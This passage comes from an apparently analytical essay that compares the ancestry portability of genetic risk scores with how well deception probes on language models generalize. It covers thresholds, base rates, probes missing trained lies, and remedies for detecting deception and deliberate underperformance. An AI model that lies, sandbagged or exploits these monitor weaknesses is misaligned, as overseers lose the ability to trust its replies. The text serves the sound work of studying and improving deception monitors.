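Despite the correlation of −0.95 that Ding and colleagues report, Wang and colleagues found that genetic distance explained little of how well a score worked for a given person. Across 69,500 individuals, distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in squared prediction error for height. A measure of neighbourhood deprivation explained more than distance did for most of their 15 traits, though never more than 0.53%.

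The two studies measure different things. Ding and colleagues based their −0.95 on expected accuracy, which they calculated from how uncertain each person's genetic value should be, assuming that variants have the same effects in everyone. They did not compare predictions with people's actual traits, so their measure leaves out the luck and circumstance that make one person's height differ from the prediction.

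An invented example shows how much averaging errors over groups can strengthen their correlation with distance. Suppose a score explains 20% of a trait's variance for the people nearest to the original sample and none for the most distant, with a steady decline between them and people spread evenly over the range. If errors follow a bell curve, distance explains only about 0.2% of the variation in individual squared errors, even though the score is useless at the far end. Averaging the errors over groups of 278 people, the size Wang and colleagues used, would raise the correlation with distance to about 0.6, and groups of 5,000 would raise it to about 0.95. Distance can therefore correlate strongly with a group's average error while predicting almost nothing about one person's error, and a weak correlation across individuals does not show that distance is harmless.

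The conclusion can also depend on the measure used. For type 2 diabetes, Wang and colleagues found that as distance increased, the share of people the score flagged who had the disease stayed roughly constant, while the score identified a larger share of all cases.

For lie detectors, AUROC also describes groups of answers, but a monitor has to classify one answer at a time, which requires a threshold. In the table of detectors, the first probe's AUROC on trained lies was still 0.75, while its balanced accuracy was 0.52. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had set it so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary replies. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means the probe caught about 5% of the lies.

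When lies are rare, individual alarms are unreliable even if the probe works as intended. Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how an earlier study had set its probe's threshold, and found that the probe caught 73% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate, not the 96% or more originally reported. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, the probe flags 73 of them along with 999 honest replies, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct. That can be good enough for choosing which replies to examine more closely, but not for concluding that a particular reply was a lie. Given the loss of accuracy on trained lies, the absence of an alarm is also very weak evidence that a reply is honest.

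### Which remedies have worked

The obvious remedy is more varied training data. In genetics, the East Asian drinking score shows how much accuracy a sample from the right population can add, though the gain came mostly from one variant. For probes, the evidence is mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained 640 probes on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, drawing the same number of examples from between 1 and 28 scenario families. Only 16 of 108 comparisons showed a clear gain from more families. When Cooney and colleagues used the more varied instructions that Natarajan and colleagues had written for different types of deception, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. By contrast, the probes that Liu and others trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well.

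Varied training data probably helps only when it breaks the correlation between lying and other features the probe could detect. If every scenario contains an instruction to deceive, the probe can rely on that instruction in all 28 families. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained to separate truth from obedience fits this explanation, because it transferred well even though its training data covered few topics.

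Another remedy is to restrict which parts of the activations a probe can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) split the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into principal components and trained probes on only some of them, to find a subset that would transfer from role-played lies to insider trading and deliberate underperformance. A language model that evaluated the components could partly recover a good subset without any examples from the new settings. This is useful because developers seldom have labeled examples of the lies a monitor will face.

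Geneticists would like to replace markers with causal variants. This would repair the loss of accuracy from linkage disequilibrium, but not the loss from differences in frequency, environment or effect. Based on the figures from Alemu and colleagues, at least three quarters of the loss in South Asian ancestries would probably remain. A probe built from causal features might have similar limits if a model uses different features for different kinds of lie.

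To test this, researchers could look for directions whose ablation changes whether a model lies, build one probe from those directions and another in the usual way, and compare the two on types of lie absent from the training data. The first probe might well do worse on the training data, because it couldn't rely on cues that predict lying there but don't affect whether the model lies.
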